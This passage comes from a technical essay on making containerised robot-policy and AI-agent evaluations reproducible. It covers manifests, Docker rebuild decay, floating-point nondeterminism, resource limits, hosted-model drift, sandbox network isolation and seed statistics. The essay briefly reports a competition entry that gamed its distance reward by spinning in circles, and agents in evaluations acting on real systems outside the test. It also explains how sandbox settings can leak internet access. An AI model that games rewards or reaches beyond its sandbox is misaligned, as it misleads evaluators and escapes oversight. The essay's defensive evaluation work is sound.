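  policy: registry.example/robot-policy@sha256:71ab0e...
  simulator: registry.example/robot-sim@sha256:c05d93...
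  scorer: registry.example/robot-score@sha256:e8f117...
episodes:
  task: SafetyPointGoal1-v0
  seeds: 1000-1199
  max_steps: 1000
  starting_states: starts.json
  starting_states_sha256: 4d70ba...
host: host.yaml
command: ./run.sh manifest.yaml
```

The "host" entry points to a description of the machine, which the images do not cover.

The manifest contains the hashes of the policy, the images and the starting states, so a hash of the manifest covers all of them. If the developer sends this hash to the auditor before the test, she can't later replace the policy or loosen the claim undetected. The hash can't show whether she had already run the test privately.

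### One command that runs everything

The command in the manifest starts a script that does the following in order:

1. It computes the hashes of the policy file and the starting states, and stops if either differs from the manifest.
2. It downloads the three images by digest and starts the policy and the simulator.
3. It waits until both respond, then runs the 200 episodes.
4. It starts the scorer, which reads the log and writes the number of violations and successes to a file.

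Haubold and Linke (2023) found in *An Architecture for Unattended Containerized (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Webots* that waiting for a response is harder than it sounds. They trained a simulated Robotino, a wheeled robot, in the open-source simulator Webots. The simulator and the training program ran in separate containers and communicated through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is messaging software for robots. The training program started Webots when needed and loaded the right world without anyone at the screen.

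A simulator's process can be running before the simulator is ready for commands. Haubold and Linke's program therefore checks whether the simulator's control point has appeared on the network. They also found that Webots kept the processor busy between steps, even with nothing to simulate, so their program pauses Webots during those gaps.

They compare their design with Deepbots, an earlier tool that trains robots inside Webots, and concede that theirs is more complex and error-prone. In return, a scheduling system can start training runs with no human present, and the people who train the policies need not learn Webots. The real Robotino also accepts ROS messages, so the same kind of program can steer the physical robot. For an audit, a run that needs no human is worth the extra complexity, because the auditor might do any manual step differently.

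### The log and the clean machine

The log should record the robot's position, sensor readings, action, reward and cost at every step of every episode. Even with a hundred eight-byte numbers per step, 200 episodes of 1,000 steps take up only 160 megabytes.

If the log contains the positions and sizes of the robot and the hazards, the auditor can work out whether they overlapped without rerunning anything. With only the costs calculated by the simulator, a replacement scorer could do no more than add them up, including any mistakes in them.

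A full log also helps when two runs give different results, because the auditor can look for the first step at which the logs differ. A difference at step zero suggests a wrong seed or file. If the logs match for 400 steps and then begin to differ, first in the last decimal place and later in higher ones, rounding on different hardware is the more likely cause.

Finally, the developer tests the package on a clean machine. Her own computer probably contains things she has forgotten, such as a library she installed two years ago or a robot model the simulator once downloaded. She sets up a new virtual machine, downloads the images, disconnects the machine from the network and runs the command. If the simulator still tries to fetch a file from the internet, the run fails and she can fix the package before the auditor receives it. A colleague who has not worked on the project should carry out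 this test using only the written instructions.

The experimenter should also run the test once with a policy designed to drive through hazards. If the scorer reports zero violations in that run, it is broken.

### Why the build file is not enough

A build file is a few hundred bytes and easy to read, while an image may take up several gigabytes, so many developers publish the build file and assume anyone can recreate the image from it. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, found this belief in the scientific literature too. One psychology paper they reviewed claims that Docker "guarantees full computational reproducibility" and treats sharing the build file as equivalent to sharing the image.

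They tested the belief on 5,298 image builds from GitHub projects. All of these builds had succeeded between July and October 2023, and the researchers had a record of the settings for each. Less than two years later, 3,836 of them (72%) still worked. A missing base image explained only 43 of the failures.

Successful rebuilds are more worrying than failed ones, because an auditor at least notices a failure. Malka and colleagues could compare the original and rebuilt software for 1,096 images. Only 70 of these, about 6%, had the same version of every package after rebuilding. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Most of these changes were small, but 523 images had gained or lost at least one package. An auditor who rebuilt the robot's simulator this way might get a slightly different physics engine without any warning.

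The images come from one collection of GitHub projects, and other collections would give different rates. Of 121 official Docker images, whose build files are maintained by experts, 106 (88%) still built.

Other studies found lower success rates, partly because they had no record that the builds had ever worked. In *Dockerfile Flakiness* (Shabani, Alian and colleagues, 2024), 55% of 18,055 projects failed to build on the first attempt. The researchers rebuilt the other 8,132 about once a week for nine months in 2023, without changing the build files. Roughly 10% of those failed at some point because of something outside the project's code, most often a library or base image that had changed or disappeared.

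One example installed Python libraries on top of the latest version of Alpine, a small Linux system. It worked until a new Alpine release stopped pip from adding libraries to the system's own copy of Python. The usual advice is to pin versions, which means naming an exact version instead of accepting the latest. Another project had pinned its base image, which contained an old version of the Go programming language, but not the libraries it installed on top. Newer releases of those libraries eventually stopped working with the old version of Go.

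In the 2026 study, Malka and colleagues checked build files against recommendations from the literature, such as pinning packages and deleting temporary files. Whether a project followed them explained only about 5% of the variation in whether its image still built, and 12% of the variation in how many packages had changed version. Partial pinning may be one reason these figures were so low. A lock file that covers every library should work better than pinning only some packages, but it does not help when a server deletes the files it lists.

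### Keeping the experiment runnable

The simplest remedy is to keep the image. An auditor who has it does not need to rebuild anything, and she can check its digest to confirm that it is the right one. But someone has to archive it deliberately. Malka and colleagues knew where 3,620 of their original images had been stored, but 2,079 of them (57%) were no longer accessible. The developer should deposit a copy somewhere that does not delete old files, and the auditor should keep another.

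An archived image is hard to inspect, usually runs on only one type of processor, and is awkward to change. An auditor who wants to correct the scorer or try a newer physics engine needs to be able to build a new image.

Nix and Guix make rebuilding more dependable. These package managers, programs that install other software, build each package from a complete recipe that includes its source code, build settings and all the packages it depends on. According to *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring such builds, Nix identifies every recipe by a hash. A change to any part of the recipe, including the packages it depends on, therefore produces a different hash. Both tools can also produce ordinary container images, so the auditor can run the test without installing either tool.

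*Reproducible container solutions for codes and workflows in materials science* (2025) notes that a build file that relies on pip, or on a Linux system's own installer, gives the same image on different machines on the same day, but not necessarily on different days. Guix can install packages from its collection as it stood on a chosen date. The researchers switched to Guix for most of their software, but could not package a few programs with it.

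Guix still needs the source code. As Courtès, Sample and colleagues (2024) explain in *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, it checks the hash of every source file and stops if the hash is wrong. If the original website is gone, Guix looks for the code in Software Heritage, a public archive with more than 17 billion source files. The archive stores the contents of compressed files but not the files themselves. Guix needs the hash of the compressed file to match, so the project wrote a tool that records how to rebuild such files from their contents. The tool could take apart 97.3% of the roughly 41,500 compressed source files that Guix uses. This approach assumes free software, but many robot policies depend on Nvidia's proprietary libraries for graphics cards.

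Before their Docker study, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from 2017 to 2023. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that over 99% still built. This figure is not directly comparable with Docker's 72%, because the Nix builds took their source code and tools from the project's own storage, while the Docker builds had to find everything on the open internet. But that storage is part of what Nix offers its users, so some of the advantage is real.

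A stricter goal is a bit-for-bit reproducible build, in which two people who follow the same recipe get identical files. Anyone can then confirm that an image was built from the published code with nothing added. Ordinary Docker builds rarely meet this goal. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried 2,000 GitHub projects and built each of the 1,123 that worked twice in a row with the same tools. Only 30 pairs, or 2.7%, were identical. Another 209 matched once Solarin set all timestamps to a fixed date, which brings the total to 21%. The remaining pairs differed in other leftovers of the build, such as system logs, caches and compiled files.

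Such differences are often harmless. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go language from its published build file, two of its five layers differed from the original, one of them by nine bytes, because of timestamps and similar details. But a digest shows only that the bytes differ, not whether the change is malicious, so someone has to inspect it. Even Solarin's recommended template for a build file starts from a movable tag, although the same paper advises developers to pin the base image.

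Nix does much better here too, with between 69% and 91% of packages identical, depending on the year. But an image contains many packages, and if each of 50 had an independent 91% chance of matching, all of them would match less than 1% of the time. A single change can also affect many packages at once. In 2020, an update to pip changed how it compiled files, and the share of Nix's Python packages that matched fell to 6% until someone fixed it. *Nix* (2026) therefore calls Nix builds "repeatable", because they reliably produce working software but not always the same bits.

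The last remedy is a signed build record, in which the image's builder cryptographically signs a statement that a particular version of the code produced a particular digest. A single signature identifies the builder but doesn't prove the statement is true. Signatures from several independent builders on the same digest are much stronger evidence, but builders can only produce the same digest if the build is reproducible bit for bit. In their 2025 paper, Malka and colleagues call for a system that combines signed records, stored copies of the results and automatic checks, and note that few such systems have been built.

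| Remedy | What it lets the auditor do | Measured success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived image | Run the original software | 43% of images still accessible after less than two years, without deliberate archiving | Hard to inspect or change |
| Nix or Guix | Rebuild the same versions later, with changes if necessary | Over 99% of Nix packages, with sources from Nix's own storage | Some software is hard to package |
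| Bit-for-bit build | Confirm that an image came from the published code | 21% of working Docker builds with fixed timestamps; 69–91% of Nix packages | Small, harmless differences break it |
| Signed build record | Check who built the image and from which code | – | The signer may be wrong or dishonest |

For the robot test, the archived image matters most, and the developer should supply the build file and lock file with it so that the auditor can see what went into it. A bit-for-bit build is most worthwhile for the scorer, because an attacker who wanted to hide violations would tamper with it first. The scorer is also easier to build this way because it is a small program with few dependencies. Nix or Guix is worth considering if the protocol has to stay usable for many years, for instance because the robot will be in use that long.

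### Results from Duckietown and MORF

The papers by DeepMind and by Haubold and Linke describe how to build containerised experiments but offer little evidence that the results can be reproduced elsewhere. Two other platforms provide some evidence of this.

Duckietown is a model town in which small robot cars drive on marked roads. It hosted the AI Driving Olympics, a competition first held at a machine learning conference in 2018, where participants submitted their driving programs as containers. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers tested the entries in simulation, on standardised hardware and at a live final. A fixed interface separates the driving program from the car, so the same program can drive a simulated car or a physical one.

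Daniele (2023), in *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms*, tested how reproducible results were on the physical cars by running the same program repeatedly on one car, then on three different cars, and then in two laboratories, in Zurich and Chicago. Results varied more between cars than on a single car, but the variation was low overall and the two laboratories obtained similar results. This is more encouraging than the result from Lynnerup's group, whose robot arm diverged under a fixed seed. However, the arm's task was harder to reproduce because the arm was learning as it moved, so small differences could grow from one update to the next, while the cars ran a finished program.

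The competition also produced an example of a badly written claim. One entry learned, through reinforcement learning, to earn a high score for distance travelled by spinning in a circle. A container would have reproduced this behaviour on any machine. Zilly and colleagues concluded that robotics needed better benchmarks and a smaller gap between simulation and reality.

MORF, the MOOC Replication Framework, runs machine learning experiments on data from online university courses, for example to predict which students will drop out. Researchers submit a container image and a short script, and MORF runs them on student records that privacy rules forbid the researchers to download. In *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability*, Gardner, Yang and colleagues (2018) used MORF to repeat a study that had compared several prediction methods on a single course. That study had concluded that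 the LSTM, a type of neural network, beat the other methods by a large margin.

On 45 courses, the LSTM was one of the worst methods. In most cases the confidence intervals overlapped, so none of the methods was clearly best. This does not quite refute the original result, because Gardner and colleagues did not tune any of the methods and could not use the original settings. The original researchers had not recorded all the settings and no longer had the code. With a container from the first study, MORF could have run the same program on the new courses.

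MORF keeps every image it runs, so this should not happen to its own experiments. It deposits the scripts and settings in Zenodo, a research archive that gives each item a permanent identifier, but stores the images in a public Docker registry. Many images had vanished from registries in the 2026 study, so the images need the permanent archive at least as much as the scripts do.

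## What can change the result when the container stays the same

An auditor who runs the developer's archived images and checks their digests has exactly the same files as the developer. She can still get a different result, because a container uses the host's processor, graphics card, memory and network connection. In an agent evaluation, the language model also usually runs outside the container, often on the model provider's server. The protocol has to describe these conditions too, and some of them affect results much more than others.

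### Sums that depend on the machine

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. In double precision, the usual format for scientific programs, a number has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Just above 2⁵³, which is roughly 9 × 10¹⁵, this is no longer enough for every whole number, and only the even ones remain. The number 10¹⁶ + 1 does not exist in this format, so the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. The order of a calculation can then change its answer:

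(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and a graphics card shares this work among many small processors, called cores. One card might split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and then add the five results. A card with more cores might use ten sums of 10. The two cards round at different points, so the last digits of their results can differ.

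The image contains the neural network library, but many such libraries pick the fastest routine for the processor they are running on, so the same image can run different routines on different machines. The graphics driver, which belongs to the host, may also translate part of the program into instructions for the particular card. On one machine, the results are usually stable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a short program that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics card and gets the same bits every time. A different card or library version may give different bits, but those will usually be the same on every run too.

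The order in which numbers are added affects the result more in formats with fewer digits. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores only seven binary digits after the leading one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In that order, the BF16 result is about 1.008. If the 1 comes second, each small number is lost to rounding and the result is exactly 1.

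Yuan and colleagues also measured how this affects test scores by running four language models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Each model answered the same problems on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes (the number of problems the model processes together). The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning. FP16 is a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than BF16, and FP32 is the 32-bit, or single-precision, format.

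| Test | Standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 | In FP16 | In FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.04% | 1.12% | 0.12% |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy (programming) | 1.67% | 1.28% | 0.37% |

The paper's summary describes the first figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates it. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 values means the best and worst are at least 17 points apart. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On the larger tests, the spread was between one and two points.

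Reasoning models are affected most because they write long answers in which the two most likely tokens are often almost tied. In one example, a reasoning model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose a different word and the rest of its answer changed. Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation of this model's answer length on the AIME problems averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that doesn't reason at length.

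Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. FP32 removed most of the variation but not all of it, as the table shows. It normally doubles the memory a model needs, so they also wrote software that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. The robot's policy is a small network, so using FP32 for it takes almost no extra computing resources. The protocol should therefore specify the numerical format, and the log should record the processor, the type and number of graphics cards, the driver version and the batch size.

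### How a control loop enlarges a difference

A rounding error has no practical effect on a single movement of the robot. But a finished policy is subject to a cascading effect like the one in training, because each movement changes the next sensor reading. Suppose that two runs start a distance d₀ apart and that the distance changes by a factor g at each step. After n steps it is

dₙ = d₀ · gⁿ.

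In single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits, the initial difference d₀ might be 10⁻⁷ metres. If each step multiplies the difference by g = 1.05, the two robots are a centimetre apart after about 240 steps of a 1,000-step episode. In double precision, with d₀ at 10⁻¹⁶ metres, reaching the same separation takes about 660 steps. Higher precision delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. If g is 0.95, the difference shrinks and stays too small to notice.

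A real policy can shrink or amplify small differences between runs, depending on where the robot is. On open floor, the robot keeps correcting its course towards the goal, which tends to remove them. Near a hazard, a tiny difference can send it round the other side. A violation is also all or nothing, so a difference of a millimetre can change whether an episode counts against the developer.

Rounding changes which episodes contain a violation, much as a new set of seeds would, but it should leave the violation rate roughly the same because it has no particular tendency to make a robot safer or more dangerous. It can still undermine a developer's claim of zero violations, since one new violation disproves it. If rounding alone can push the robot into a hazard, the robot was passing that hazard with almost no margin, and the auditor will want to know that. The developer can easily check for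 this by running the 200 episodes on two different machines before she makes the claim.

Physical robots are also sensitive to timing. In the packaged simulation, time stops while the policy calculates, but a real robot keeps moving, so on a slower computer it acts on older sensor readings. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, partly because the simulator's clock had none of the irregular delays of real hardware. The paper treats timing as something to measure separately, on a rig that connects the real controller to a simulated warehouse and a real gripper and logs the time of every command.

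The paper also proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on, so a perfect rerun of the simulation does not make up for missing timing data. This seems right for the warehouse robot, because Lynnerup's group suspected delayed sensor readings when runs on its real arm diverged despite a fixed seed.

### Memory and time limits

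In an agent evaluation, the host also limits how much the agent can do. Agents install software, start programs and run tests inside their container, and the host can stop the container if it uses too much memory.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve through a command line, did not match the official leaderboard. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), as many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

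The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor power. Container software has two settings for each resource: an allocation that the host reserves in advance and a hard limit. The host kills any container that exceeds its hard limit on memory. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the recommended value, so a brief peak in memory use could end a task. The service that runs the official leaderboard allows such peaks.

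Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended values to no limit. It kept the model, the tasks and the harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) the same.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended values | 5.8% | – |
| Three times those values | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
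| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended values mostly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes could explain less than half of that gain, even if every one had become a success.

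Anthropic attributes the rest to methods that only work with plenty of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some AI models begin by installing many data science libraries. This works under generous limits, but under tight ones it exhausts the memory before the agent has written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with the standard library, which needs less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

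SWE-bench, a benchmark based on bugs in real software projects, was less sensitive than Terminal-Bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. The Terminal-Bench effect was in the same direction for several Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic had not rigorously tested other developers' models.

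Its main recommendation is to specify the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent needless crashes, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the guaranteed allocation met both conditions. But in a small experiment almost any difference is within the noise, so a developer who runs few tasks could justify a very generous limit. She should also state how large a difference her experiment could have detected.

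Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the resource settings match. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If the host kills an agent's container halfway through a simulated cyberattack, a simple scoring program records a failure, and the model looks less capable than it is. The log should therefore record killed containers separately from attempts that failed for other reasons.

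Terminal-Bench 4.0, released later in 2026, adopted Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings that did not affect the results. They also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses the task or exceeds its maximum output. Claude Sonnet 5 still hit the time limit sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The calibration isn't an independent check of Anthropic's findings, since the person who wrote Anthropic's study and designed the method also ran these experiments.

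Terminal-Bench's jump from 3.0 to 4.0 reflects a new numbering scheme that would suit any containerised protocol. A change in the first number means users must run the test again, for example because the tasks or the agents' resources have changed. A change in the second means they can keep the old runs but must score them again, and a change in the third means old results remain valid. Terminal-Bench treats pinning a previously unpinned library as a change in the third number, which is safe only if the pinned version is the one that produced the old results.

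Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps at most 10 megabytes of a command's output by default. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect's built-in sandboxes cut off the beginning of anything longer and still report success, so a scoring program that reads the output could miss part of it. The person who runs the evaluation can change this limit with a setting on the host. With Docker, Inspect also runs up to two containers at once per processor by default. A host with more processors can therefore run more agents at once, and they may compete for memory or disk access.

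### Models on someone else's server

Many agent evaluations test a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and receives requests over the internet. An auditor can start an identical container and still be testing a different model, because the provider can change what runs under the same model name.

A model name such as "latest" works like a movable image tag: the provider can point it at new weights, the numbers that training produced. Some providers offer dated names for fixed versions, but the auditor cannot compute a hash of weights she doesn't have, so she has to trust the provider not to change them. The same weights can also behave differently under different serving software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites evidence that identical open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed differently at different providers.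 Likely causes include differences in the template that turns a conversation into the model's input and in quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

Answers can vary even when the provider changes nothing and the temperature is zero. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

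Yuan and colleagues had blamed rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which a graphics card's cores finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the second part of this explanation, because the calculations a language model needs to produce an answer do not normally depend on which core finishes first. It instead blames batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to use the card more efficiently. Each core can complete whole sums on its own when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is.

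The two groups' measurements do not conflict, because Yuan's team deliberately varied the batch size and the graphics cards, and both change the order of addition under either explanation. But the explanations lead to different remedies. An auditor could do little about timing between cores, but the main cause is batching, and software can remove its effect by always splitting a sum in the same way.

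Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that always splits a sum in the same way. It divides 1,000 elements into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are idle. With this software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software and 42 seconds with an improved version. Evaluators can accept this slowdown, but a provider with millions of customers is less likely to. Even with the new software, results can still differ between two types of graphics card.

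Variation of this kind appears in commercial services too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that answers to thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service diverged at a small number of token positions. Such divergences may be harmless in a biography, but an agent acts on what it writes. One different token can change a command and therefore the files in the container, which affect the agent's next decision. The robot's control loop has the same feedback. In an agent, the resulting differences add to the ordinary variation between runs.

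Traffic also affects how quickly a model responds. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times did, although it had not measured this formally. If a task has a time limit, slower responses leave the agent time for fewer steps. Running the evaluation at several times and on several days averages out some of this noise.

For a hosted model, the protocol should record the provider, the full version name, the temperature and other settings, and the date and time of every request. The developer can also include a few fixed questions that she and the auditor both ask before and after the test. Short answers are best. In the Feynman experiment, batching changed nothing in the first 102 tokens, so a clear change in several short answers would suggest that the provider has altered something. If the answers stay the same, the model may still have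 changed in ways the questions don't reveal.

### One image on two networks

An agent that searches the live web takes a slightly different test each time. Pages change or disappear, search engines reorder their results, and someone may publish the solution to a task. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

The usual remedy is a frozen document collection. The developer saves a set of documents with a search index, puts both in an image and gives the agent a search tool that queries only this collection. The image's digest then identifies the documents as well as the software. The collection must contain many irrelevant documents alongside the useful ones, or the search becomes too easy. It cannot include every page that a future agent might want, and saved pages do not respond when an agent logs in or submits a form. A frozen collection is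 therefore better for comparing two runs than for estimating what an agent could find on the real web.

Freezing the documents does not help if the agent can still reach the internet. The host, rather than the image, sets the network rules, usually from a Compose file, which lists a task's containers and their settings. If a task has no Compose file, Inspect generates one that disables the network. If the developer supplies one, it replaces the generated file completely. UK AISI warns that Docker's default then applies, which allows outgoing internet connections. A developer who adds a Compose file only to raise the memory limit could connect the agent to the internet by accident.

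METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, runs Inspect evaluations on a platform called Hawk, which has the opposite default. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* lists what each setting does when Hawk runs containers on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines.

| Network setting in the developer's Compose file | Docker | Hawk, at its "standard" level |
|---|---|---|
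| No setting | Internet access | No internet access |
| "none" | No network | No network |
| "bridge" | Internet access | Internet access for all the task's containers, except those set to "none" |
| Internal network | Only other containers on the same network | Only other containers on the same network |

In the first row, the same image and Compose file allow internet access under Docker but not on Hawk. If an agent finds a solution online under Docker and fails on Hawk, the two scores measure different things. The developer should therefore always specify the network setting explicitly. The robot test needs an internal network, because "none" would also prevent the policy and the simulator from exchanging messages.

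A container's network setting applies only to programs inside that container. Inspect and its web search tool run outside it, so an agent in a sealed container may still be able to search the web. Some providers also run searches or code for the model on their own servers. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises users to treat such tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk evaluations, unless the evaluation is specifically about them. The protocol should list every tool the agent has and where each one runs.

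Network settings matter for safety as well as reproducibility. In 2026, the security news site CyberScoop reported on evaluations in which agents had acted on real systems outside the test. Before the first run, a script should try to connect from inside the container to an outside address and record whether it succeeded. This tests the actual network, whereas the Compose file shows only what the developer intended. If a connection that should be blocked succeeds, the script should stop the evaluation.

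### Levels of isolation

How strictly to isolate an agent depends on what it might do. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents it from escaping the sandbox or damaging the host machine. Network isolation controls which other systems it can reach. The three are largely independent, so an agent may, for example, need full internet access and strong protection of the host.

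A short label can record all three choices. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) uses the AISI label "TO.H2.N2" for an operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure she owns and trusts. The letters H and N appear to stand for host and network, each with its own level. Such a label is convenient in a protocol, but it can't replace the settings themselves, since two platforms may implement the same level differently.

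Inspect always keeps the model and the evaluation program outside the sandbox and sends in only the commands that the model requests. The toolkit offers three places to run these commands:

- Docker Compose runs one or more containers on a single machine and is the easiest to set up.
- Kubernetes suits larger environments, and starts and stops containers as needed.
- Proxmox runs virtual machines, which UK AISI recommends for high-risk evaluations because they separate the agent from the host more strongly.

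METR's Hawk groups several settings into two levels, "standard" and "strict". At "standard", the agent usually works in an ordinary container, and each task sets its own network access. At "strict", containers run without special privileges, the person who sets up the evaluation sets network access for all its tasks, and the sandbox normally runs on a hardened runtime, which puts a barrier between the agent and the host's kernel.

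Stronger isolation can change the result of a test, because a program that works with one kernel may fail with another. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products on one machine. One used ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel, so the agent saw the host's kernel version. In the other four the agent saw different versions, because three run small virtual machines with their own kernels and the fourth, gVisor, imitates a kernel in software.

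METR documents several such effects on Hawk. Under one hardened runtime, 32-bit programs and the Chromium browser's own sandbox don't run by default. Under another, each new program waits until the system has recorded its start. With half a processor, a loop that only started programs one after another managed about 35 a second in the more restrictive network modes and about 410 in the open mode. With 64 such loops running in parallel, the difference disappeared. An agent that compiles software one file at a time could therefore run out of time in a sandbox that hardly slows down other agents.

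Isolation can also undo the calibration of resources. One of Hawk's hardened runtimes fixes each container's memory and processors at their hard limits, which the container cannot exceed even briefly. If the task sets no hard limit, the guaranteed allocation becomes the maximum, the same arrangement that caused so many crashes in Anthropic's strictest configuration. A task author who wants to allow for short peaks therefore has to set a hard limit above the guaranteed allocation.

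At the strict level, some changes produce no error message. If a task asks for access to ten websites and the evaluation's settings permit eight, Hawk drops the other two, and the agent gets only failed connections. Someone who reads the score alone might conclude that the agent couldn't do the task. An auditor who needs stricter isolation than the developer used should first test both environments on a few tasks with known outcomes, to see whether the isolation itself makes them fail.

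### Writing down the host

The manifest for the robot test refers to a file named host.yaml. It can separate the conditions that the developer requires from those that the script records on whichever machine it runs. The values here are again only examples:

```yaml
required:
  numerical_format: float32
  memory_guaranteed: 4GB
  memory_limit: 12GB
  processors_guaranteed: 4
  episodes_at_once: 1
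  network: internal
  isolation: ordinary_container
recorded:
  processor: "model and number of cores"
  graphics_card: none
  kernel: "version"
  containers_killed: 0
  outside_connection: failed
  started_at: "date and time"
```

If the auditor's machine does not meet a requirement, the script stops before the first episode. The recorded values may differ from the developer's, and the auditor checks them only if the results do not match. An agent evaluation needs more entries, including the model's version and provider, the tools that run outside the container, and the digest of any document collection.

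Anthropic considers identical hardware ideal for both the containers and the model, but accepts that it is often impractical. An auditor who can't match the developer's machine can look for the cause of a disagreement by changing one condition at a time. For example, she can run the test on the processor alone, then with a graphics card, then with a different driver, and compare the logs after each change. Nagarajan's group did not change conditions one at a time when it moved its program to a second computer.

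## How many runs are needed, and when two results agree

An auditor has to establish that two results differ by more than chance would explain before she looks for a cause, because even runs done honestly rarely give exactly the same number when their seeds differ. The size of the difference that chance can explain depends on how many runs each side did and on what the developer claims.

### One policy or a whole training method

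An auditor needs many episodes with one trained policy to support the claim that the policy is safe. To support the claim that the training method yields safe policies, the auditor needs to test several policies trained from different seeds, because even ten thousand episodes with one policy provide very little information about policies trained from other seeds.

Suppose she trains S policies and tests each on E episodes. Let s_train be the standard deviation of the true violation rate between policies, and s_ep the standard deviation of the outcome between episodes of the same policy. The variance of the average violation rate is then approximately

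s_train²/S + s_ep²/(S × E).

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the measured average. It is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. If an episode counts as 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the episode variance s_ep² is p(1 − p), where p is the violation rate.

For a violation rate of 10% and a spread of 4 percentage points between seeds, s_ep² is 0.09 and s_train² is 0.0016. Five seeds with 100 episodes each give

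0.0016/5 + 0.09/500 = 0.00032 + 0.00018 = 0.0005,

which is a standard error of about 2.2 points. Extra episodes reduce only the 0.00018. Even with a million episodes per policy, the standard error would stay at about 1.8 points, the square root of 0.00032. The only way to get below that is to train more policies.

| Training seeds | Episodes per policy | Standard error for the training method |
|---|---|---|
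| 1 | 500 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 50 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 25 | 1.6 points |

All four rows use 500 test episodes. With a single seed, the standard error for that one policy is only 1.3 points, so the result looks precise. The developer cannot detect the 4.2 points, because measuring the spread between policies takes more than one policy.

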